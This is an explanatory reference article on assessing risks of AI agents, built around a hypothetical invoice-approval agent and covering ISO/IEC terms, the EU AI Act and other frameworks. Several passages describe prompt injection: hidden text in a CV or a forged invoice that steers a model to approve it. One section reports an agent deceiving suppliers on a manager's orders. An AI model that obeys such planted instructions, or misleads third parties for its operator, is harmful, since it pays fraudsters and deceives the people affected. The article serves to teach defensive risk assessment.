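# Risk assessment for AI systems: misuse, model failure and effects on connected systems

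## What a risk assessment of an AI system is

A risk assessment of an AI system is a structured study of what could go wrong when it is used, how likely and how bad each harm would be, and what the people responsible should do about it. The method is much older than AI. Engineers use it for machinery and medical devices, companies use it for projects and finances, and much of its vocabulary comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. AI changes what is assessed more than it changes the method. Software built on a language model (a model that takes in text and produces text) can respond differently to the same input at different times, and it can follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a document. When it has access to other software, it can also act on its errors. An assessment therefore has to cover people who misuse or attack the system, failures that no attacker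 caused, and the effects of both on connected systems.

### The invoice agent

In this hypothetical example, a company receives 4,000 supplier invoices a month by email, averaging $2,500 each and totaling $10 million. An AI agent reads the invoices, matches each one to a purchase order (the record of what the company agreed to buy), approves those up to $10,000 without human review, and writes the result to the company's ledger. A payment run each night sends the money for approved invoices, about $333,000 on average. The company also sends the agent's traces (the stored records of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs) to an outside monitoring service.

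An assessor can tell from the $2,500 mean alone that no more than a quarter of the invoices reach $10,000, because a larger share would push the mean higher. So at least 3,000 invoices a month fall under the limit, and the agent can send any of them for payment before a person has looked at them.

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as working in a loop: the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. They use "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the software that connects the model to particular tools and services. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and communications, gives a fuller list of an agent's parts in its *Model AI Governance Framework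 for Agentic AI* (2026): the model, its instructions, memory, planning, tools, the protocols for communicating with tools and other agents, controls such as access limits and human approval, and logging.

The invoice agent's instructions are the company's payment rules, its tools open the mailbox and write to the ledger, and its permissions include approving invoices up to $10,000. The AI system consists of all these plus the model, the memory, the logs and the people who operate it, including whoever handles invoices above the limit.

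### Hazard, harm, risk and control

The basic terms come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the harm's probability and its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures have been taken to reduce it.

The agent's right to approve invoices on its own is a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Approving a forged invoice would be a hazardous event, the guide's term for an event that can cause harm. The harm is the lost money, and the risk is that loss together with its estimated likelihood and size. A control is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of the harm, such as requiring a clerk to phone the supplier before the company accepts new bank details. The chance that the fraudster answers the phone is part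 of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the control in place.

ISO/IEC break the probability down further into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Here, the exposure is 4,000 invoices a month and the hazardous event is a wrong approval. The harm can be limited in the hours between approval and the nightly run, when somebody can still stop the payment. The split is useful because it shows how the company could raise its risk without changing the model, for example by switching to instant payments.

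Some authors use these terms differently from others. ISO's general vocabulary of risk management, as quoted in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) call the way a system fails the "failure mode" and use "hazard" only for the resulting impact, so they class a data breach as a hazard, while most other schemes would class it as a harm.

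An AI risk assessment also needs a broader definition of harm than ISO/IEC's, which covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment. That definition doesn't fit the leak of a supplier's bank details well. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) also includes non-material harm, such as discrimination and loss of confidentiality.

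### Why the assessment covers the deployed system

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) represents an agent as a tuple, A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T its set of tools, E the environment it runs in and P its authority and privileges. Security risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and the agent exercises the excess through its tools, particularly where untrusted input can influence the agent.

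Hold M fixed, then, and vary the rest. Give the invoice agent read-only access: it opens the mailbox, searches the purchase orders and produces a draft that a clerk checks and enters by hand. A supplier on an open purchase order, one with no fixed total, bills $900, and the model reads $9,000. The clerk has the invoice next to the draft and will probably catch the mistake. Now give the same model the right to approve invoices and write to the ledger. The same misreading passes under the $10,000 limit and goes out that night, and the company has paid $8,100 too much. No test of the model alone could separate the two cases, since the model produced the same wrong figure in both. (Read-only access is not harmless either. An agent that can read every invoice may still disclose one.)

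The contrast is sharper when someone attacks the system. Prompt injection is text in a model's input, often inside a document or web page, that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. This can work because the model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one continuous text and predicts what comes next, without any firm separation between instructions and data.

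Prompt injection resembles an older weakness in databases, which programmers fixed with queries that keep data and commands separate. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix and advises treating prompt injection as a residual risk. On this view, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. Anyone who can email the company an invoice can add text to the input of its model. The likely result of an attack is a misleading draft if the model has read-only access, or a payment if it has approval rights.

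In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model's safety generally depends on how it is used. Their main example is the phishing email. Its text is often an ordinary request to open a link, and the malicious content is on a page the model never receives. A model could therefore refuse to write all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also concede that the argument is weaker for accidents and prompt injection than for misuse.

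A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of their points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. The invoice agent example supports this view. If one model misreads one total in 500 and another misreads one in 10,000, then at 4,000 invoices a month the first makes about eight errors and the second fewer than one. An assessor should take that difference into account, but how much each error costs depends on the agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) states that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" that agents can introduce. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), which proposes a standard inventory of an agent's components and powers, makes delegated authority a separate item for review.

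### The steps

The usual sequence is to set the scope, identify risks, analyse them, evaluate them, treat them and review the result. It follows ISO 31000, a 2018 standard for organisations of any size or sector, which ISO does not offer as a basis for certification. Formally, only identification, analysis and evaluation make up the assessment, but in practice one team tends to carry out all the steps and record them in one document.

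To set the scope, assessors write down the system's parts, its users, its intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The intended purpose is the use the provider says the system is meant for. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can be predicted from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Assessors also decide where the system ends. The payment run and the monitoring service contain no AI, but an assessment that left them out would miss most of the damage.

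The assessment should also ask at this point whether the task suits an agent at all. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which on a plain reading rules out the invoice agent. IMDA is more permissive. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that may require human approval, but also describes arrangements in which only payments above a preset amount need it. The company has chosen the more permissive approach, and its assessment should explain why.

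The team identifies risks by asking how each part of the system could lead to harm. It records them in a risk register, which lists each risk with its ratings, controls and owners. Khoo and colleagues build every entry from an element of the system, a way of failing and a resulting impact. The ways of failing are failure of the agent itself, outside manipulation, and malfunction of a tool or resource. Some combinations make no sense, and Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support. This keeps the register short, but it could also exclude an unpublished failure specific to one company's ledger.

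Analysis estimates how likely each risk is and how severe its consequences would be. Among the factors that raise severity, IMDA lists access to sensitive data, the power to change records as well as read them, and actions that are hard to reverse. Likelihood rises with autonomy, with the complexity of the task and with exposure to outside systems. The invoice agent follows a fairly fixed procedure, which helps, but its input comes from anyone with an email account. (Scales for turning such judgements into ratings come later.)

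In evaluation, the organisation compares the analysed risks with what it has decided it can tolerate. The company might tolerate a few duplicate payments a month, which suppliers mostly return, but no payment to an unchecked bank account.

The choices for a risk above that line are to avoid it, reduce it, transfer it (through insurance, for example) or knowingly accept it. Among measures that reduce risk, ISO/IEC rank safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. For the agent, the first choice would be to remove its ability to change bank details, the second to block payments to new accounts automatically, and the third to send staff a memo asking them to be careful. IMDA similarly advises that an access limit that stops the agent from calling a tool is better than an instruction not to call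 it.

ISO/IEC also warn against measures that reduce one risk but create another that is intolerable. The company's monitoring service could be such a measure, because it may catch bad approvals sooner but also receives a copy of every trace.

Review means repeating the assessment after an incident or a change, such as a new version of the model, another tool or a higher approval limit. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, but checks its permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

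### Writing a scenario

To rate a risk such as "hallucination" or "fraud", an assessor needs a written scenario that traces how a cause leads, through the system's action, to a harm. The template has six fields, filled in here with an ordinary, plausible case.

| Field | Example: a duplicate payment |
|---|---|
| Cause | A supplier emails a reminder and attaches the invoice again, with the number in a different format. |
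| Path | The agent treats it as a new invoice, matches it to an open purchase order, approves $2,500 and writes a second ledger entry. The nightly run pays it. |
| Harm | The company pays $2,500 that it does not owe. |
| Who is affected | The company, and the supplier's bookkeeper, who has to trace the extra money. |
| How it is noticed | The supplier reports it, or a clerk finds it when comparing the ledger with supplier statements. Possibly nobody does. |
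| What can be undone | A clerk can reverse the ledger entry at once. The money comes back only if the supplier returns it. |

The last two fields are easy to leave out, but they often determine how serious a case becomes. For example, a wrong payment causes little trouble if a clerk finds it before the nightly run, but it becomes a loss if an auditor finds it a year later.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) calls the events between an AI system's deployment and the harm a "chain of harm". It counts an incident as AI harm only if a direct link connects the system's behaviour to the outcome. An assessor who cannot write down the path from the system to the harm has not shown that link.

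### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied more than 200 reports of real incidents and sorted their causes into six mechanisms. The first three are intentional, and the other three are unintentional. These mechanisms make a good checklist for the cause field.

| Mechanism | How the harm arises | A case at the invented company |
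|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm. | Managers have the agent built to stall small suppliers' invoices on purpose. |
| AI misuse | A user turns the system to harm against the developer's intentions. | An employee splits an $18,000 bill in two to slip a crony's invoices under the limit. |
| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker subverts the system. | A forged invoice carries hidden instructions. |
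| AI failures | The system errs, malfunctions or produces biased output. | The agent reads $900 as $9,000. |
| Failures of human oversight | The person supervising does not catch or overrule a bad output. | A tired approver passes everything the agent recommends. |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does damage in its setting. | The agent holds every invoice without an order number, and small suppliers go unpaid. |

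To test the categories, Hoffmann applied them to a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 cases. Most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms. AI failure was involved in 89 of the 200, by far the largest group. In 48 incidents, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one for the purpose, because outsiders seldom learn which model was involved. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so the counts do not add up to 200.

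Two of her cases bear directly on an agent with human approvers. A testing organisation ran voice-recognition software over recordings of an English test that immigrants to the UK had to pass, to find people who had sent someone else to take it. The software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid, but this check did not prevent an absurd outcome. They invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled visas on that basis. In Chicago, a gunfire detection system led to about 70 police dispatches a day, double the earlier number, and officers reached emergency callers more slowly, even though nobody had attacked or misused the system.

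The company cannot estimate a probability from any of this. The database draws on journalism, so it over-represents striking events, as Hoffmann says, and an overpaid invoice rarely makes the news. A count of incidents also does not include the systems that ran without one. The six mechanisms describe where harm begins but not how far it spreads, which matters just as much for an agent connected to a ledger and a payment run.

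### Impact assessments, data protection and security reviews

Organisations produce several documents that resemble a risk assessment, and the law requires some of them for some systems. An example with four people examining the invoice agent shows how these documents differ.

A risk assessment covers any harm from any cause, so one for the invoice agent lists the duplicate payment, the forged invoice and the leaked trace. An AI impact assessment starts instead with the people affected. ISO (2025) describes its standard for impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, as guidance on how AI systems and their foreseeable uses may affect individuals, groups and society. The main entry for the invoice agent might be a two-person joinery firm that waits six weeks for its money because its invoices never carry an order number. Hoffmann recommends impact assessments to address integration harms such as this,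 and wants them to include consultation with those affected.

A data protection impact assessment is narrower, because the EDPS understands risk as risk to the rights and freedoms of the people whose personal data a system processes. Some of the company's suppliers will be sole traders, whose invoices show names, home addresses and bank details, and the traces send these details to an outside firm. The assessment would cover that disclosure, but not a double payment between two large companies.

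A security reviewer looks for ways an attacker could get into the system. The reviewer asks who can send mail to the agent's inbox, whether the agent has its own credentials or shares a clerk's, and whether someone who broke into the monitoring service could reach the ledger from there. The review may well not cover errors that no attacker caused, such as a misread total, although the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include inaccuracy among the risks of agents. IMDA treats threat modelling, the part of security work that sets out the steps an attacker might take, as a source of better scenarios for the risk assessment, not as a substitute for it.

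The trace export could appear in all four documents: as a leak, an exposure of small traders, a transfer of personal data and a target for theft. The company can write that scenario once, then rate the harm relevant to each document.

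## What laws and standards require it to cover

The EU's AI Act is the main law that requires risk assessments specifically for AI systems. It entered into force in August 2024, and Article 9 requires a "risk management system" for every AI system the Act classes as high-risk. This duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. If the company in the example built its own invoice agent and does business in the EU, it is both provider and deployer.

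The agent is probably not high-risk, so Article 9 probably does not apply to it. The company still has duties under data protection law, accounting rules and, in the UK, a recent fraud offence. Voluntary frameworks cover some of what these laws leave out.

### Is the invoice agent high-risk?

The European Commission's *Article 6*, a page in its online edition of the AI Act, gives two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. A system can qualify as a product, or as a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to check that product before sale, as it does for some medical devices. A system can also qualify if its intended purpose is on a list of uses covering eight areas, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in *Annex III*.

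| Area | Uses on the list | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition | No |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity | No. Even at a water company, paying bills is not a safety function |
| Education | Admissions, assessment, exam monitoring | No |
| Employment | Hiring, terms of work, allocating tasks by behaviour, monitoring staff | Not as designed, but yes if it scores the clerks |
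| Essential services | Public benefits, people's creditworthiness, life and health insurance, emergency calls | Not as designed, but possibly if it rates sole traders' credit |
| Law enforcement | Certain uses by or for the authorities | No. The company checks invoices for itself |
| Migration and borders | Certain uses by or for public authorities | No |
| Justice and elections | Assisting judges, influencing votes | No |

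The agent comes closest to being classed as high-risk under the employment and credit headings. Its traces already record how long each clerk takes over an invoice above $10,000 and how often the clerk overrules the agent. If managers had the agent turn those records into a score for each clerk, it would be evaluating people at work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat either monitoring or evaluating workers as enough to make a system high-risk, whether or not pay is affected. A version that flagged a likely mistake only to the clerk concerned, to help with the task, would stay outside the high-risk class. The employment heading can also cover systems that evaluate freelance suppliers. One of the Commission's examples is a system that ranks self-employed lawyers by response time and ratings.

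Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. The Commission gives the example of software that compiles attendance records into a monthly report for managers without judging anyone. Systems that profile people are never exempt, and scoring a clerk would count as profiling.

The credit heading in Annex III would become relevant if the company began paying some suppliers in advance and had the agent judge whether they could repay the money. The heading covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, so a system that rates only incorporated companies is outside it. Sole traders are a less clear case, because the draft guidelines count them as natural persons in their commercial activity, but also give an example that excludes a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business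 using only business data. It is hard to apply both passages to a joiner whose business account is also the household account. Systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud are exempt from the credit heading, so an agent that looks for forged bank statements would not become high-risk under that heading.

Because the class depends on intended purpose, the company could raise the invoice agent's approval limit from $10,000 to $1 million without making the agent high-risk. Adding a human reviewer would not take the clerk score out of the high-risk class, because the European Commission regards human involvement as irrelevant to whether a use is on the list. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents with a significant effect on the world could fall outside the Act's core duties, and the invoice agent is a fair example. "Not high-risk" is a conclusion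 about the agent's purpose under the Act, so an assessor should not use it as a severity rating in a risk register.

If a company buys its agent, the classification also depends on how the vendor presents it. Many vendors sell general-purpose agents for finance, hiring and other office work. Under the draft guidelines, an agent presented this broadly is high-risk unless the vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses, and an exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. A deployer that gives an ordinary agent a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The Commission also assesses linked agents as one system when they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so the company would still have a high-risk system if it left the invoice agent unchanged and had a second agent score the clerks from the first agent's traces.

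These guidelines are a draft and will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Article 9 step by step

Suppose the company does add the clerk score, which brings the system under Article 9. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as it stood in July 2026. The provider must run "a continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life, with four steps:

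1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. For example, a clerk who gets the most difficult invoices could look slow and lose a promotion.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. The company might intend the score to show who needs training, but a manager could use it to choose whom to dismiss.
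3. Evaluate other risks that appear in data from monitoring after release. Six months of records might show that part-time clerks score lower for the same quality of work.
4. Adopt targeted measures against the risks. The company could correct the score for the difficulty of each invoice and block managers from exporting it to personnel files.

Paragraph 5 requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under all four steps, as far as technically feasible. This makes it hard to argue that a provider has to estimate the risk of misuse but need not do anything about it. The wording of step 4 could support that argument, because it refers only to the risks from step 1, which concern intended use, while misuse first appears in step 2.

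Under paragraph 5 of Article 9, the provider may stop reducing risk only when it judges the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The overall judgement matters because several small risks, each acceptable alone, can add up to an unacceptable one. Article 9 sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable". It ranks the measures for reducing risk, with better design first, then controls for the risks that design cannot remove, then information and training for deployers. This order is close to the one in ISO/IEC's guide to safety standards. The provider must also consider how much technical knowledge it can expect a deployer to have.

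Providers must test the system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance. For the clerk score, a threshold might be the largest acceptable gap in scores between full-time and part-time clerks who do equally good work. A provider that set the threshold after seeing the results could call almost any gap acceptable. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

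Article 9 leaves out much that the company would want to know. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it may not cover a clerk who lends out a password. More importantly, it concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a forged invoice for $9,000 costs the company money but usually threatens none of these. The provider of a high-risk version of the agent could therefore write a full Article 9 file with little in it about invoice fraud, although Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

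### When the duties begin

The Act's high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are products or are built into them. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed both.

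The regulation's stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard (one that the EU has requested and published for this purpose) is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines for the high-risk standards, in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

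Systems in use before the start date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 9 would apply to the company's clerk score if it were introduced in January 2028, but not if it were introduced in November 2027 and left unchanged, even though the clerks would face the same risks. An agent is unlikely to stay unchanged for long, however, and replacing its model could count as a significant change.

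### Duties that apply anyway

Part of the AI Act applies to the ordinary invoice agent. Article 4, as amended in 2026, requires providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. For this company, those measures should include telling the clerks who review large invoices how the agent tends to go wrong.

Data protection law affects the assessment more. The sole traders' details in the invoices and traces are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The company has to secure them, limit how long it keeps them and have a suitable contract with the monitoring service that receives the traces. If the processing is likely to pose a high risk to the traders, the company must also carry out a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant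 effects on a person. This restriction might apply if an agent refuses to pay a sole trader and nobody reviews the refusal.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company with shares listed in the US to report on whether its controls over financial reporting are effective. One of the oldest of these controls is to divide the work of paying an invoice among several people, so that nobody can both approve the invoice and record it in the books. The invoice agent matches, approves and records invoices. An auditor would probably object to an employee with those powers, so the assessment should explain what replaces the division of work.

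The UK offence of failure to prevent fraud is easy to misapply to this example. It comes from the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 and took effect on 1 September 2025. A large organisation commits it when an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of these conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. The company pays suppliers $120 million a year, so it very likely meets the turnover condition.

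The offence is relevant when an employee deceives people for the company's benefit. If an outsider sends the company a forged invoice, the company is the victim and is not guilty. But a manager might have the agent tell small suppliers that their invoices failed a check, when they passed, so that the company can hold on to the cash. The agent is not a person and cannot commit the fraud, but the manager can commit it through the agent. UK government guidance names risk assessment as one of the principles behind reasonable procedures, so an assessment that covers only frauds against the company is incomplete.

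### What the voluntary frameworks add

Clause 6.8.3 of ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), is titled "AI system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse", and the sample template in the final draft has a separate entry for each. This division is useful because the same event can belong in either entry and need different controls. If a company pays an invoice twice because its agent misread the number, it needs better matching. If a supplier has learned that changing the number gets an invoice paid twice, the company also needs to monitor that supplier.

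The standard's definition of misuse covers what can result from the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". A forger is not an intended user of the invoice agent, so an assessor who followed the definition strictly would leave out the most obvious attack on the agent. The AI Act's definition, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, is not limited to intended users.

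ISO/IEC are more specific than the AI Act about when to repeat an assessment. The triggers in the final draft include changes to the intended use, the users, the data, the system's performance, its operating environment and the law. The new assessment should come before the change takes effect. The company would therefore assess a higher approval limit for the agent before anyone raises it, while the company can still decide against it. The draft also permits a short preliminary assessment to decide whether a system needs a full one, provided the organisation documents its criteria. When several AI systems are connected, the organisation should consider assessing them together. On a narrow reading, this advice would not cover the company's payment run, because it contains no AI.

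ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts the general risk management process of ISO 31000 to AI. It covers risks to the organisation's own objectives, so a $9,000 loss to a forger counts whether or not it affects fundamental rights. Neither standard is compulsory, and the two work best together.

In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work into four functions: setting responsibilities and policies (govern), describing the system and its context (map), testing and tracking the risks (measure), and deciding what to do about them (manage). The framework predates most agents. NIST asked for public comment on the security of agents in January 2026. In February, it began an initiative on agent standards, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published a profile that applies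 the NIST framework to agents. Singapore's IMDA published a framework specifically for agents in January 2026 and updated it in May. The risks it lists include wrong actions, unauthorised actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems.

Banks have assessed mathematical models for much longer. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that attributed model risk to errors in the model and to incorrect use of a sound model. It also covered the combined risk from models that depend on each other or share data and assumptions, which is close to what this reference calls common-cause failure. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines under which financial institutions would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. None of this binds a company that only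 pays invoices, but its bank may ask similar questions.

| Document | Misuse and attacks | Failure without an attacker | Spread to other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Requires evaluation of foreseeable misuse; cybersecurity is in Article 15 | Risks in intended use, with tests against thresholds set in advance | No separate step; the definition of misuse includes interaction with other systems |
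| ISO/IEC 42005 | Clause 6.8.3, with misuse defined by intended users | Clause 6.8.3, with its own template entry | Suggests considering one assessment for connected AI systems |
| NIST framework | Treats security and resilience as marks of a trustworthy system | Does the same for reliability and safety | Includes harm to interrelated systems, such as supply chains and finance |
| IMDA framework | Uses threat modelling to set out an attacker's steps | Lists wrong and biased actions | Lists disruption to connected systems as a risk of its own |
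| US bank guidance (2011) | Covers incorrect use of a sound model more than attack | Covers errors in the model | Covers combined risk from models that share data or assumptions |

Article 9 and ISO/IEC 42005 are weakest on how problems spread to connected systems. A company could follow either carefully and still not record that a wrong approval leads to a payment the same night. IMDA's list is the most useful for identifying that scenario.

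### Are assessments at intervals enough?

Gardhouse and colleagues make a more basic objection, that the AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries at deployment and a fairly stable level of risk afterwards. They argue that this assumption poorly fits an agent that acts and adapts over long periods, and that regulators cannot supervise such an agent through intermittent oversight. They also find that the Act gives malicious misuse relatively little attention. The concern about long-running agents extends to misuse because a person could exploit one through a series of steps, none of which looks wrong on its own.

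Article 9 partly addresses this by requiring a continuous process in which step 3 uses data from monitoring after release. But the provider still chooses what data to collect and how to examine it, and that choice can matter more than how often anyone reviews the data.

Suppose the employee who splits a crony's $18,000 bill into two $9,000 invoices does so once a month. Each half matches a purchase order and is under the limit, so the agent follows its rules every time. Every quarter, an auditor draws 200 of the 12,000 invoices at random and checks them one by one. Six of the 12,000 are half-bills, which together pay the crony $54,000. The sample has about a 10% chance of containing at least one of them, but a single half looks like any other invoice. The chance that it contains both halves of the same bill is about 1 in 1,200.

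The main fault in this case is that the auditor examines single invoices when the misuse consists of pairs. Checking every invoice on the day it arrives, but still one at a time, would not help. A weekly total for each supplier and each employee who raised the orders would expose the first split bill. A quarterly review that used such totals would also find the pattern, but only after the company had paid, so the objection to periodic assessment is right about the delay.

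The objection is stronger where the agent's surroundings change between assessments. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them and did not recognise that people were exploiting its prices. Anthropic repeated the trial months later with better models and more oversight, and results in its own offices improved substantially. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Two offices are a small sample, but a good result in one did not predict how different people would treat the agent in the other.

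The same difficulty arises with the invoice agent whenever the company adds suppliers or opens a new mailbox. The model's developer cannot test for one company's circumstances in advance. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models requires developers to test them as part of agents, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe. But every such developer must assess only four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. A developer could assess all four without considering whether its model would approve two invoices of $9,000 from the same supplier.

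## Misuse and how to foresee it

The company therefore has to work out for itself how people might misuse its invoice agent. The AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse is a good starting point, even though the agent is probably not high-risk. Article 3 defines it as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems ...".

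### What the definition covers

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is whatever the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The provider's wording therefore affects what counts as misuse. Suppose the company's documentation says that the agent approves invoices that match a purchase order. A manager orders cleaning that nobody carries out, and his brother's firm bills for it. The invoice matches the order, so on a strict reading the manager has used the agent for its intended purpose. The payment would clearly be misuse if the documentation said instead that the agent approves invoices for goods and services the company needed and received. A company that writes its own description should include the conditions that make a payment proper.

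The human behaviour in the definition need not be malicious or come from a user. The Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable", but one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the Articles) refers to "readily predictable human behaviour". A practical test is whether the behaviour would surprise someone who does the work. An experienced accounts clerk would not be surprised to see a bill split to get it under a limit, because people did that long before AI. The clerk may never have heard of prompt injection, so the company should also ask someone who knows how people attack these systems.

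Interactions with other systems can cause misuse that nobody intended. For example, a supplier's billing agent might resend every unpaid invoice each morning under a new number, and the invoice agent might pay the same bill several times.

It is less clear whether a stranger who emails a forged invoice "uses" the agent. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, so a provider could argue that attacks belong in its cybersecurity file. An assessor can avoid the question by listing attacks in the risk register whichever Article covers them.

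### Four kinds of misuse

People use the word "misuse" for at least four different things, and each calls for different controls.

| Kind | Who does it | What the person wants | Example | Control to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless use outside the purpose | An authorised user | To get ordinary work done | A clerk asks the agent whether a supplier's contract is fair | Make the proper route easier, or block the function |
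| Deliberate abuse | An authorised user | Something the person has no right to | An employee raises a false purchase order | Divide the work among several people and look for patterns |
| Outside attack | Someone with no authority over the system | To turn the system against the company | A stranger sends a forged invoice | Limit the agent's powers and check facts at their source |
| Help with harm to third parties | An authorised user | To harm or deceive someone outside the company | A manager has the agent tell small suppliers that valid invoices failed a check | Train the model to refuse, and review outgoing messages |

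A model that refuses to help with crimes gives little protection against a forged invoice, because approving an invoice is an ordinary request. A filter that detects hidden instructions in emails does not stop an employee from submitting a false order. One incident can involve two kinds of misuse, for example when an employee tells a forger which amounts are approved without review.

### Hard cases

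A genuine bill for $18,000 arrives on a Friday. The person who reviews large invoices is away until Wednesday, and the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries, so a clerk avoids the review by asking the supplier to send two bills for $9,000 instead. This is careless use outside the purpose, because the company owes the money and the clerk gains nothing beyond avoiding the delay. An auditor might still call it abuse, because the clerk knowingly evades a control. A useful test is whether the person would stop if the proper route were quick. This clerk would, so the company should appoint a second reviewer, but an employee who splits a crony's bill would carry on. The company still has to watch for split bills from honest clerks, because they make dishonest ones harder to spot.

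An employee who arranges a payment to a relative's firm commits deliberate abuse if the firm did no work or overcharged, or if the employee hid the relationship. This is not an outside attack, even though the money goes to an outsider, because the scheme depends on the employee's right to raise orders. There is no misuse if the employee declared the relationship, a colleague chose the firm and the price was fair.

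A supplier who hides instructions to the agent in an invoice is an outside attacker, even if that supplier has traded honestly for ten years. The company lets suppliers submit claims for payment, which the agent should check, but it has never let them direct the agent. A visible note asking for payment by the 30th is not an attack, since any clerk could read and ignore it.

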